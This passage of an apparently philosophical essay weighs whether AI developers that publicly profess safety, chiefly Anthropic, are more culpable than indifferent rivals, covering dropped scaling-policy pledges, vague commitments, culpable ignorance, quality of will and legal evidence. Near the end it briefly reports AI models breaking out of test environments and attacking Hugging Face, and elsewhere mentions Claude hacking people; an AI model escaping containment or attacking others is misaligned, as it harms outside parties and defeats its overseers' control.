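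Mowshowitz describes an earlier case that is harder to call a promise. Many people had the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and it later did. He allows that the company may never have strictly promised this, but says it must have known that people believed it and were basing major decisions on it. If that is right, Scanlon's weaker duties apply, and the company should have corrected the impression before anyone changed jobs because of it.

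The MisAnthropic Statement says that Anthropic weakened its pledges *quietly*. That is a poor description of February 2026, when the company published the new policy with a long explanation. It fits the dropped pledge about finances better. However, Anthropic announced the February change on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no chance to object beforehand.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause looks like a broken promise, even if the pledge had not yet required a pause. The company says that its models have approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them, and that it applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution. But if I promise on Monday to drive you to hospital on Friday, and on Wednesday I tell you that I won't, I have gone back on my word, because you haven't agreed to release me. Telling you early is much better than not turning up, and Mowshowitz gives Anthropic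 credit for giving notice early.

### Excuses for dropping a pledge

The excuse that rivals did not follow is only partly true. Anthropic itself notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, but there was no assurance that they would stop if they had to. Under version 2.2, the excuse applied only if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic changed this rule because it expected to need the excuse later. In version 3.0, it says that a situation in which careful developers stop while others carry on "has not yet arisen", but looks likely enough to prepare for.

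Whether Anthropic was right to loosen its pledge to stop depends on why it would need to go on. Imagine a mountain guide who promises her clients that they will turn back at two o'clock. If a storm blows up from the valley and the safest place is the hut above them, she should go on, because she made the promise for their safety. If she goes on because a rival's party is about to reach the summit, she has given in to the temptation that the promise was meant to resist. Anthropic says that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, which would make its situation like the storm. Its critics think it is trying to keep up with its rivals. Both motives could be behind the same decision, and a company that profits from going on is not the best judge of which it is acting on. The guide can ask her clients whether they agree. Anthropic couldn't ask everybody, but it could have published a draft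 of the change and waited a month for comments.

The excuse that circumstances changed works best when nobody could have foreseen the change when making the promise. Some of what Anthropic reports does seem new, such as how little its biology tests prove in either direction. But earlier versions of its policy had already dealt with this kind of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, if the company couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it. The argument that one company alone can't meet the highest requirements is weaker still. It might excuse a developer that had promised to have the safeguards ready by a certain date, but Anthropic had promised to pause if they weren't ready, which a company can always do.

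*Revision was always allowed.* Every version of the policy allowed for amendment, and Mowshowitz reports that in October 2026 Dario Amodei, replying to a critic, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The strength of this excuse depends on how much the company could change. A landlord who lets a flat with "house rules that may change" can move the bins, but he can't turn off the heating in January. If Anthropic's power to amend was similarly limited, dropping the pause probably went beyond it. If the power was unlimited, the company broke no promise, but the pledge had never assured anyone of much, and the company can't take credit for it as a firm commitment.

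On an intermediate reading, Anthropic promised to follow its policy or to tell everyone before it stopped. That promise is modest but real, and Anthropic kept the spirit of it by publishing version 3.0 openly. The revising developer keeps the same promise when it publishes a new testing rule before the release. On this reading, Anthropic committed a clearer breach when it silently dropped the pledge about finances, though that was a much smaller matter.

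You can be right to break a promise and still owe an explanation, as when you miss a friend's wedding because you stopped to help at a car crash. Habryka similarly thinks that Anthropic was right to abandon its old policy, because it was obviously unworkable, but that the company should never have published it. If so, some of the blame is for making the promise in 2023, when the company had too little reason to think it could keep it. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They thought all along that Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather have an honest policy than a strict one that nobody follows.

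### Pledges that are too vague to break

Two studies have looked at AI companies' pledges more systematically. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments to the US government. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. For each question, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

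The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple had signed only that July. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy, was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero on this measure.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company had kept its word, not that the company had broken it. A company may have good reasons for not describing its defences against thieves, and some of the signatories hardly build models and have few weights to protect. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the drafting. For instance, the companies agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams", which doesn't specify how much power those teams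 should have.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI graded what twelve companies' safety frameworks commit them to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. These scores are low, but the standard was demanding. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework.

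Much of the problem was wording that left decisions to the company. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for stating how much risk they would accept. Stelling and colleagues say this makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

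A pledge worded so that the company can't break it is nearly useless to everyone else. Suppose a hospital thinks a developer is equally likely to test its model for two, four, six or eight weeks. If the developer promises at least eight weeks and the hospital trusts it, the hospital can rule out the three shorter periods. If the developer promises "appropriate testing" and decides for itself what is appropriate, the hospital learns nothing about how long the testing will last, because any of the four periods would keep the promise.

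Ranking developers by how many pledges they have broken would therefore be unfair. A developer that makes ten exact promises and keeps eight has given people more to rely on than one that makes ten promises too vague to break. Anthropic got the highest mark for what it had pledged, and it has also drawn some of the angriest complaints about broken pledges. These facts are probably connected, since outsiders can tell that a company has broken a pledge only if the pledge was fairly definite. This doesn't excuse the breaches, but critics who count them should also consider what rivals never promised.

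A vague pledge can still mislead customers. If a developer says "appropriate testing" knowing that they will take that to mean eight weeks, it owes them a correction under Scanlon's weaker duties, even though it never promised eight weeks. If it chose the words to mislead them, it has also deceived them.

### Promising what one already owed

Developers often promise to do what they already had to do. If your neighbour promises not to poison your well, the promise adds very little, because he had no right to poison it anyway. If he does poison it, your main complaint probably won't be that he broke his word. The hospital can release the developer from the eight weeks it was promised, but it can't cancel a duty the developer already had, such as the duty not to endanger the farmer.

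A promise adds more when the existing duty is vague. People can agree that developers should test their models with reasonable care and still disagree about how many weeks that takes. A developer that promises eight weeks has settled the question for itself. If it then tests for only three, it can't defend itself by saying that three weeks is within the normal range for the industry, whereas an indifferent developer that promised nothing could at least try.

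The promise makes the greatest difference when it requires more than the developer already had a duty to do. Suppose that five weeks of testing is adequate and that both developers stop after five. The indifferent developer has done nothing wrong, but the professing developer has broken its promise to test for longer. This wrong is small, and the hospital might well forgive it, but it consists entirely of breaking the promise. If both developers instead stop after three weeks and endanger a great many people, the professing developer has still broken its promise, but that is a much smaller part of the wrong it has done.

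A broken promise also differs from deception because the release itself can break a promise, whereas a lie about testing is a separate act, like the drunk driver's tax fraud. A developer that promised to wait eight weeks before releasing a model, then released it early, did so despite having one more reason to wait than the indifferent developer had.

A developer's safety promise can make a release that breaks it worse in itself, rather than just adding a separate offence, but only as a wrong to the people who were given the promise. If a man promises his wife never to drive after drinking and then drives drunk past a school, he wrongs her by driving. The children he might have hit have the same complaint against him as they would against any other drunk driver.

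## What the developer knew and what it cared about

Nobody lied to the farmer or promised him anything. If the professing developer is still more to blame than the indifferent one for endangering him, the reason must be its state of mind when it released the model. One could argue that the professing developer is worse because it knew what it was doing, or that the indifferent developer is worse because it didn't care.

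### Degrees of knowing

The argument from knowledge is short:

1. Endangering people is worse if you are aware of the danger than if you aren't.
2. A developer that warns the public about a danger is aware of it.
3. So a developer that warns about a danger and then creates it is more to blame than one that creates it without a word.

Criminal law broadly accepts the first premise. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, grades offenders by four states of mind. Suppose someone uses a model to make a poison, and people die. In the Code's terms, the developer acted:

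- *purposely*, if it wanted those deaths;
- *knowingly*, if it was practically certain that the release would cause them;
- *recklessly*, if it consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of them, and so fell far below the standards of a law-abiding person;
- *negligently*, if it should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't.

Even if a developer knows that its release carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, it has acted recklessly, not knowingly, because it is far from certain that the disaster will happen. The risk can be substantial even at those odds, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people amounts to a thousand expected deaths. To be reckless, the risk must also be unjustifiable. Surgeons often take much bigger risks with their patients' lives, but we don't call them reckless if the operation was the patient's best chance.

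Recklessness also depends on what the developer believed. The AI critic Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, tells readers not to worry about human extinction within five years. Even if he is right, a developer that went ahead believing there was a 10 percent chance of killing everyone has shown that it was willing to take that risk, like a man who fires a gun at a crowd without realising that it isn't loaded. Going ahead would not show the same willingness in a developer that shared Marcus's view and had good grounds for it.

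### Does a silent rival know less?

The conclusion follows only if the silent developer is less aware of the danger. Suppose two ski guides read the same avalanche bulletin and lead their groups up the same slope. One reads the bulletin aloud before setting off, and the other puts it in his pocket. The guide who reads it aloud knows no more than the other, but her warning makes it easier to prove what she knew and gives her clients a chance to stay behind. Our two developers are in the same position as the guides because they get the same worrying test result.

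The leaders of AI companies can't easily claim that the danger never occurred to them. Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But people can sign such a statement without taking it in, just as many smokers know the statistics on smoking without taking them in.

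Jacob Coxon thinks OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how well their staff understand the stakes of AI. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years of research at the two companies, and posted his reasons online. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but race anyway because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Marcus notes that Coxon spent most of those three years at OpenAI, so he had less time to form an impression of Anthropic.

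If Coxon is right, the first premise makes Anthropic's staff more culpable than their less thoughtful counterparts at OpenAI, at least on this count. But they would be more culpable because they understand the danger, so the same would be true if Anthropic had never mentioned safety in public. Coxon also says that many executives and senior researchers choose words that sound sensible in the press and express more fear in private. If so, anyone who judged their awareness of the danger by their public statements would underestimate it.

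Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, replied to Coxon in public, writing that "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, says Hubinger means it, having worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before there was money in them.

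These replies are strong evidence of what senior people at Anthropic believe, but they don't make those people any guiltier than a researcher elsewhere who believes the same and says nothing.

### Culpable ignorance

A developer may be unaware of a danger because it didn't do the research it should have. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and blinds it. A medical journal had explained the danger, but the doctor hadn't read it. He is clearly to blame for not keeping up with his field, but less clearly for the blinding, since he was doing what he thought best for the baby. A colleague who neglected the same journal might have had no premature babies to treat that month, and it seems odd that luck should make the doctor so much guiltier than his colleague.

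Gideon Rosen takes this much further in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003). A doctor who acted from ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for being ignorant. He is to blame for that only if it came from an earlier failure for which he is also to blame, such as not reading the journal. If he skipped the journal because he didn't realise how important it was, we have to ask whether that ignorance was his fault too. Rosen thinks these questions can stop only at something the doctor did while knowing that he shouldn't, so all blame goes back to an act that someone knew at the time was wrong.

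Rosen applies this to moral ignorance as well. A Hittite lord more than three thousand years ago may not have been to blame for owning slaves, when hardly anybody in his society questioned slavery.

Rosen must excuse the indifferent developer if it sincerely believes that companies owe strangers no more care than society pays for, unless it came to believe this through some failure that it knew to be wrong. The yielding developer, which thinks it ought to test for eight weeks but stops after three, has no such excuse. So on Rosen's view, a sincere profession of safety counts against a developer that falls short, because it shows that the developer knew better. But a developer that held the same conviction privately would be just as much to blame.

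In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), Elizabeth Harman rejects Rosen's conclusion. Someone who knows that an act will hurt people, and sees nothing wrong with it, already knows the facts that make it wrong. He doesn't care enough about those facts, and Harman thinks people are to blame for wrongs that come from caring too little, whatever they believe about morality. Her view still excuses the nurse with the mislabeled bottle, who doesn't know the relevant fact.

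Harman's view seems more plausible here. It would be strange to excuse a company for endangering thousands of people on the grounds that it had honestly never seen why their deaths mattered. The comparison with the Hittite lord is also weak, because anyone who runs an AI company today has heard the objections many times.

### Refusing to find out

The argument from knowledge may seem to favor companies that don't look for dangers. A developer that takes safety seriously runs more tests and learns more about what could go wrong. If that knowledge makes it more culpable, it may have a legal reason to stop testing.

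Criminal law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Charles Jewell drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He said he had noticed the compartment but didn't know what was in it. In 1976 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for a crime that required knowledge, reasoning that a person who deliberately avoids confirming what he suspects is as culpable as one who knows. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it isn't.

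Suppose a developer's engineers say that a new test might show its model can help people build weapons, and the managers cancel the test so that nobody can later prove they knew. The managers can hardly claim ignorance of the risk, since it was their reason for cancelling.

In *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), the legal scholar David Luban distinguishes foxes from ostriches. A fox avoids learning the truth so that he can later deny knowing it, and he would have gone ahead even if he had known. An ostrich avoids the truth because it would be uncomfortable to know. Some ostriches would also have gone ahead, but others would have stopped if they had been forced to look. The ostriches who would have stopped seem less culpable than someone who knows the truth and carries on, although the people they endanger are no safer.

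Outsiders can't easily tell a developer that cancelled an alarming test from one that never thought of running it. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, which independently evaluates AI companies' systems. He wants companies to disclose more about near misses and to let outsiders check their safety work, which would make it harder for them to avoid facing bad news.

### Concern that gives way, and no concern at all

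Let's now assume that the two developers know the same things and differ only in how much they care. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares two kinds of people who overindulge in pleasure. The *incontinent* person, whom we would call weak-willed, thinks he ought to stop, but gives in and regrets it. The *self-indulgent* person thinks he is right to pursue the pleasure, so he doesn't regret it. Aristotle considers the self-indulgent person worse and harder to cure. He compares a vice like self-indulgence to dropsy, which is chronic, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in fits.

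Aristotle also compares the weak-willed person to a city that passes the right decrees and has good laws but never uses them, and the wicked person to a city that applies its laws but has bad ones. The yielding developer, with its carefully written testing policy, is like the first city.

Aristotle also considers an argument that weak will is worse than self-indulgence. We might persuade a self-indulgent person to change by showing him that he is mistaken, but the weak-willed person already agrees with us, so further argument won't help. Similarly, a good argument might move an indifferent developer, but critics have nothing to teach a company that already publishes warnings about its own work. Aristotle replies that argument rarely reaches the self-indulgent person, because vice corrupts his sense of what is worth pursuing. That seems right about people who have never cared about others,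 but an indifferent company might become easier to persuade if it replaced its chief executive.

Some kinds of weakness are also less forgivable than others. Aristotle thinks less badly of people who are overcome by passion than of those who deliberate and then ignore their own conclusion, because the latter give in to a weaker temptation. Companies nearly always deliberate. A board that spends six weeks discussing whether to shorten the tests can't claim that it acted on impulse. If it also shortens them at every launch for five years, its conduct starts to look more like what Aristotle calls vice, which is continuous, than weakness, which comes and goes.

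P. F. Strawson gave the modern version of the case against indifference in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Someone who steps on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it in contemptuous disregard of your existence, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Strawson concludes that resentment is a response to the good will, ill will or indifference people show us, which philosophers now call their *quality of will*.

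Nomy Arpaly develops a theory of this kind in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that people are to blame for a wrong act to the extent that it comes from ill will or a lack of concern for what matters morally. The amount of pressure needed to make them do wrong is therefore evidence of how much they cared. Suppose that releasing a model early is worth $3 billion. The yielding developer would have waited if less than $2 billion had been at stake, while the indifferent developer would have released it early for $10. Both release the model early, but the indifferent developer put a much lower value on the lives it risked.

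Under the Model Penal Code, culpability can also depend on what a person cared about. Reckless killing is normally manslaughter, but it is murder if the recklessness shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life".

When both developers know the same things, the indifferent one's lack of concern counts against it. The farmer might object that the yielding developer's concern did nothing for him. He might even find it more insulting than indifference, because that developer recognised that his life mattered, considered what it was worth, and decided to take the money. This would be a good objection if the indifferent developer had never thought about him. But it tells anyone who asks that it doesn't care, so it has considered his life too, and decided that it is worth nothing.

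### Is pretending to care any better?

The insincere developer cares no more about the farmer than the indifferent one does. It would take the same $10 to get either of them to release a dangerous model. So if we blame people for how little they care, the two are equally to blame for the release.

A company that pretends to care about safety will sometimes have to take real care to keep up the appearance. If it runs real tests for that reason, the farmer is safer, and the company deserves credit for the tests, though not for its motives. But the two companies then no longer behave in the same way, so the example doesn't show that pretence itself is any better.

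Pretence can also seem worse than indifference because it takes more thought. To fake concern convincingly, a company has to work out what people who care about safety want to hear, and then use their concern to get their money or labour. It exploits their decency, whereas the indifferent developer ignores it. This is a reason to think worse of the company as a whole, but, as with the misled senator, the pretence gives the farmer an extra complaint only if it helped bring about the release.

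A large organisation may also find it hard to keep feigning concern, because it needs to hire people who believe what it says, and some of them will act on it. Benton reports that many of his former colleagues at Anthropic are terrified by the risks of the systems they are building. That makes it hard to maintain that *all* of Anthropic's concern is an act, but it doesn't show how much influence those people have over the company's decisions.

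### Racing because others will

In Coxon's account, people at Anthropic think they ought to continue, because somebody worse would otherwise get there first. That doesn't sound like weakness of will, which would involve thinking they ought to stop. Stanciuc calls their situation a trap rather than hypocrisy.

Amodei's response was similar. On 13 September he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) objects that Amodei gave up nothing by saying this and that it changed nothing. Coxon had said that avoiding a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, while Amodei's plan for slowing down did not involve halting training. On paddo's reading, the two men agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in control.

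Whether the trap excuses anyone depends partly on whether a careful developer's presence in the race raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 10 percent with the developer in the race. If it would be 12 percent without the developer, staying in makes everyone safer, and the risk may be justifiable. If it would be 8 percent, because the developer's presence makes the others hurry, staying in makes everyone less safe. The comparison is very hard to make, and nobody has measured the risk in either case. A developer that profits from staying has an obvious reason to believe the 12 percent figure, and if it reached that figure by avoiding evidence for 8 percent, it is being willfully blind.

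Nate Soares, writing as So8res, is not sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than your competitors. But he insists that developers have a duty to change those circumstances, and thinks they must do everything in their power to fulfil it.

In the example above, the chance of catastrophe might be only 3 percent if all the developers slowed down together. A developer that compares only 10 percent with 12 percent leaves out the outcome it should want most. Similarly, a doctor who has to ration a scarce drug may be right to give it to the sickest patient, but she should also try to get more. If she never tries, we may wonder how much she cares about the shortage.

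Soares thinks Anthropic falls short of this, partly because its leaders aren't candid. He says that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. This is a serious complaint if it is fair, because speaking plainly is one of the easiest ways to change the circumstances. But CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that Amodei had also warned that month that it might take only six months for rogue AI agents to gain control of the internet.

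Anthropic's lobbying is harder to interpret. In October, a draft of a federal AI safety bill that it had shared with a few congressional offices leaked to the press. The bill would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model needed safeguards against abuse, but that the requirements shouldn't be so strict that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. The draft looked to him like a choice to put business interests first, but it might also have been a guess about what Congress would pass.

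Soares's standard is extremely demanding, since hardly anyone does *everything* in their power about anything. A company that spent all its money on campaigning would soon lose its place at the frontier and perhaps some of its influence. A weaker version is easier to accept, in which a developer that uses the race as an excuse should try about as hard to end the race as to win it. The indifferent developer makes no such effort, though it has the same duty because it also adds to the danger.

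### Two lists of nine

The leaked bill also led to an unusually direct argument about Anthropic's motives. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine things the company had done in the past year, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker scaling policy, and the draft bill. He also objected to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

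Calvin also said that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's employees would have called them proof of greed, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). The comparison is a good test of whether those employees apply a double standard, but it doesn't show which standard is correct. They might be too generous to their own company or unfair to OpenAI.

On 21 October Amodei replied with nine decisions of his own that had made AI safer and cost Anthropic money. He said that delaying Mythos for four months, until stronger safeguards against hacking were ready, had probably lost the company much of its lead of several months. According to Constantin, Amodei also claimed that biologists joke about how strict the company's safeguards are, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. He cited Anthropic's support for a Californian safety law and for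 export controls, its dispute with the US Department of War, and its gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He conceded some of Calvin's points, according to Mowshowitz. He agreed that the letter, the bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" could all have been handled better, and he took responsibility for them. He regarded the chips and the computing deals as ordinary business.

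To see what such lists can show, suppose delaying a model costs a company *C* in lost sales and brings back *R* in reputation, goodwill from officials and avoided lawsuits. Let *M* be the amount the company would give up purely for safety. It will delay if *R* + *M* is greater than *C*. If the delay costs $3 billion and brings back $1 billion, only a company with an *M* above $2 billion will choose it. But if the delay brings back $4 billion, even an indifferent company, whose *M* is zero, would choose it, so we learn nothing about the company's motives.

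So a costly act can show that a company cares, provided we know roughly what it got in return, but outsiders seldom know this. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were expensive and doesn't think any were sinister, but he believes other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If a company had no real choice about a delay, the delay isn't evidence about *M*, however much it cost.

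Nine sacrifices are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they aren't independent. A reputation as the careful AI company might be valuable enough to justify all nine. A sacrifice the company expected to stay secret would be much better evidence than another public one.

Even when a costly act shows concern, it shows only a minimum level of concern. A driver who buys the best brakes on the market cares about safety to some extent, but he may still speed past a school. Similarly, if *M* is above $2 billion, it could be only $3 billion, and if the danger is as great as Hubinger thinks, adequate concern might require giving up far more than that.

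Calvin's list, by contrast, suggests a maximum for how much a company cared about safety. If it could have slowed down at a cost of $10 billion and didn't, it apparently valued the added safety at less than that. But this assumes that slowing down would have been the safer choice. Amodei thinks that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. Someone who sincerely believed this would buy the chips and the computing power, and so would someone who only wanted to win. The first half of Calvin's list is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. The letter to Congress and the draft bill are stronger evidence, because it is harder to see how playing down an incident or making models harder to block would help a careful company make the world safer.

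Amodei also claimed that his list far outweighs Calvin's. Comparing the two lists may be a sensible way to decide whether the world is better off with Anthropic in it, but a good record doesn't cancel blame for a particular act. A surgeon who has saved hundreds of patients is still to blame if she operates drunk. Her record matters mainly because it makes us more willing to believe that she cares about her patients and gave in to something.

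### Four developers compared

Suppose four developers each release a model with the same one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Three have seen the same worrying test result, and of these, one is sincere but weak, one feigns concern, and one is openly indifferent. The fourth cancelled the test because it suspected what the result would be. The table ranks them by how much they are to blame for the release itself, leaving aside any lies or broken promises. A rank of 1 means most to blame.

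| Theory | Sincere but weak | Feigning concern | Openly indifferent | Wilfully ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the danger | 1= | 1= | 1= | 1=, or 4 if its suspicion was faint |
| Rosen: knowing that the act is wrong | 1= | 3=, if it sees nothing wrong in the release | 3=, if it sees nothing wrong in the release | 1=, if it knew it ought to look |
| Aristotle: weakness against vice | 4 | 1= | 1= | 3, or 1= if it looks away as a matter of policy |
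| Quality of will (Strawson, Arpaly, Harman) | 4 | 1= | 1= | 3 if it would have stopped on seeing the result, 1= if not |

Aristotle says that lawmakers punish people for ignorance they could have avoided, though he doesn't discuss a case quite like the wilfully ignorant developer. He mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober.

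Rosen's theory is the only one that makes the sincere developer more culpable than the openly indifferent one, because it excuses a company that sees nothing wrong with risking people's lives. Anyone who rejects that excuse needs another reason to blame the sincere developer more.

A developer that feigns concern for safety and one that is openly indifferent are equally culpable under every theory, because they know the same things, care equally little, and differ only in what they tell people.

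## Easier to convict: stated standards as evidence and as law

Professing safety can make a developer's guilt for a dangerous release much easier to prove, even if it doesn't make the developer any guiltier. Suppose a critic wants to show that three weeks of testing was too short. Against the indifferent developer, she needs experts to say how long a careful company would have tested, and the developer will find experts who disagree. She also has to show that its managers understood the danger, and find out how long the tests lasted, which the company has never disclosed.

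A developer that professes safety has already done much of this work for her. It has named eight weeks as the right length, warned the public about what could go wrong, and dated its test reports. An American court would probably let her use all of it. The rule against hearsay keeps out many statements made outside the courtroom, but not a party's own statements when the other side offers them.

She might still lose. The company may have chosen eight weeks to be on the safe side, and its lawyers may have written the warnings to cover every conceivable danger, including some none of its engineers took seriously. But the company would then be in the awkward position of arguing in court that its own published standard was too high and its warnings overdone.

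### The failures nobody finds

Comparing companies by their number of known failures is risky because some companies are inspected more closely than others. Suppose two developers each make 100 releases and fall short of adequate care in 50 of them. One publishes its standards and test results, and outsiders discover 40 of its failures. The other publishes nothing, and outsiders discover 10.

| | Publishes | Publishes nothing |
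|---|---|---|
| Releases | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 50 | 50 |
| Failures that outsiders discover | 40 | 10 |
| Failures that nobody discovers | 10 | 40 |
| Releases with no known failure | 60 | 90 |
| Chance that such a release was really a failure | 10 in 60, or 17 percent | 40 in 90, or 44 percent |

Known failures make up 40 percent of releases at the company that publishes and 10 percent at the secretive one, so the first looks four times as bad, although the two are equally guilty. An observer can correct for this by dividing each company's rate of known failures by the share of its failures that come to light, which gives 50 percent for both (40 ÷ 0.8 and 10 ÷ 0.2). A clean record is also weaker evidence at the secretive company, where nearly half of the apparently sound releases were failures.

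In practice, the observer doesn't know those shares but can estimate them. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. The same method works on failures. Suppose journalists find 10 failures at the secretive company, and auditors who search separately find 15, of which 3 are also on the journalists' list. The journalists caught 3 of the auditors' 15, or 20 percent, so their 10 are probably about 20 percent of the total, which would be about 50. This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both groups worked from the same leaked memo, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

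An observer who can't run two searches can still estimate a range. If between 10 and 40 percent of the secretive company's failures come to light, its ten known failures imply a total of between 25 and 100, and nobody should claim to know which company is worse.

It also helps to look at failures that would have come out anyway. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A company that had published nothing about safety could have been caught in the same way. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts themselves a few days later, so a company that kept quiet about its breakouts might appear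 to have a better safety record than either.

The correction is only for comparing totals. Once somebody has proved that a particular release was reckless, it doesn't matter how likely they were to find out, and a developer that publishes a lot shouldn't be judged more leniently for its actual failures.

### What juries do with a good name

Reputation can also affect how people judge an accused company. McDonnell and King (2018), in *Order in the Court*, studied 556 jury verdicts in employment discrimination suits against large American companies between 1998 and 2008. Juries found the company liable in 297 of them. McDonnell and King measured each company's general standing by its score in *Fortune* magazine's survey of the most admired companies, and its reputation as an employer by its place on the magazine's list of the best companies to work for.

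Juries were about 10 percent less likely to find a highly admired company liable than a less admired one. A reputation as a good employer made no detectable difference at that stage. When juries did find a company liable, they punished well-regarded companies much more heavily. These are the punitive damages that the statistical model predicts for companies one standard deviation below and above the average:

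| | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| General standing | $1.32 million | $3.10 million |
| Reputation as an employer | $1.28 million | $3.56 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the employee, so juries have a lot of freedom in setting them. The figures take into account the company's size and profits, the number of plaintiffs, and the compensation the jury awarded.

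McDonnell and King explain both results by jurors' expectations. While the facts are unclear, jurors give an admired company the benefit of the doubt, but once they decide it discriminated, they feel betrayed. Jurors may not know that a company is famous as a good employer until the plaintiff's lawyers tell them, which could be why that reputation affects only the punishment.

They conclude that the courts favour prestigious companies. That may be true of verdicts, but it is less clear for punitive damages. Suppose 100 less admired companies went to trial and 50 lost. At the predicted average award, those 50 would pay about $66 million in total. If 100 highly admired companies went to trial and only 45 lost, those 45 would pay about $139 million.

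McDonnell and King couldn't tell which companies discriminate more, because they had no way to observe discrimination at firms that nobody sued. A company can also earn a place on a magazine's list without ever saying anything about discrimination, so being listed is different from professing a standard. Still, one would expect roughly the same pattern for a developer with a good reputation for safety. People might be slow to believe the first accusation, then very angry if it turned out to be true.

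Whether the well-regarded employers deserved the extra $2 million or so seems to depend on whether the employee relied on their reputation. An employee who took the job because of the company's reputation was discriminated against and can also complain of betrayed trust, like the engineer who gave up a better-paid job for a developer that misled her. But it is hard to see why the company should pay more for wronging an employee who had never heard of the list.

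### A company's own rules in court

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused harm. Courts often treat a company's own rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, but breaking those rules isn't automatically negligent. In a case that New York's highest court decided in 2005, a woman sued the Metropolitan Opera after another patron fell on her while returning to his seat in the dark. The opera house's policy was that ushers with flashlights should escort latecomers. The court ruled against her, holding that breaking an internal rule isn't even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

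This fits the view that professing safety only makes a fault easier to prove. The professing developer isn't negligent if it breaks its pledge but still tests long enough. If both developers stop after three weeks, both are negligent, but the pledge gives a plaintiff a better case against the one that made it.

The law on voluntary undertakings is harsher on companies that offer protection, because an offer can create a duty that didn't exist before. In 1955, the US Supreme Court decided a well-known case about a tug that ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Coast Guard had no obligation to provide a lighthouse, but the Court held that once the Coast Guard had provided one and led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

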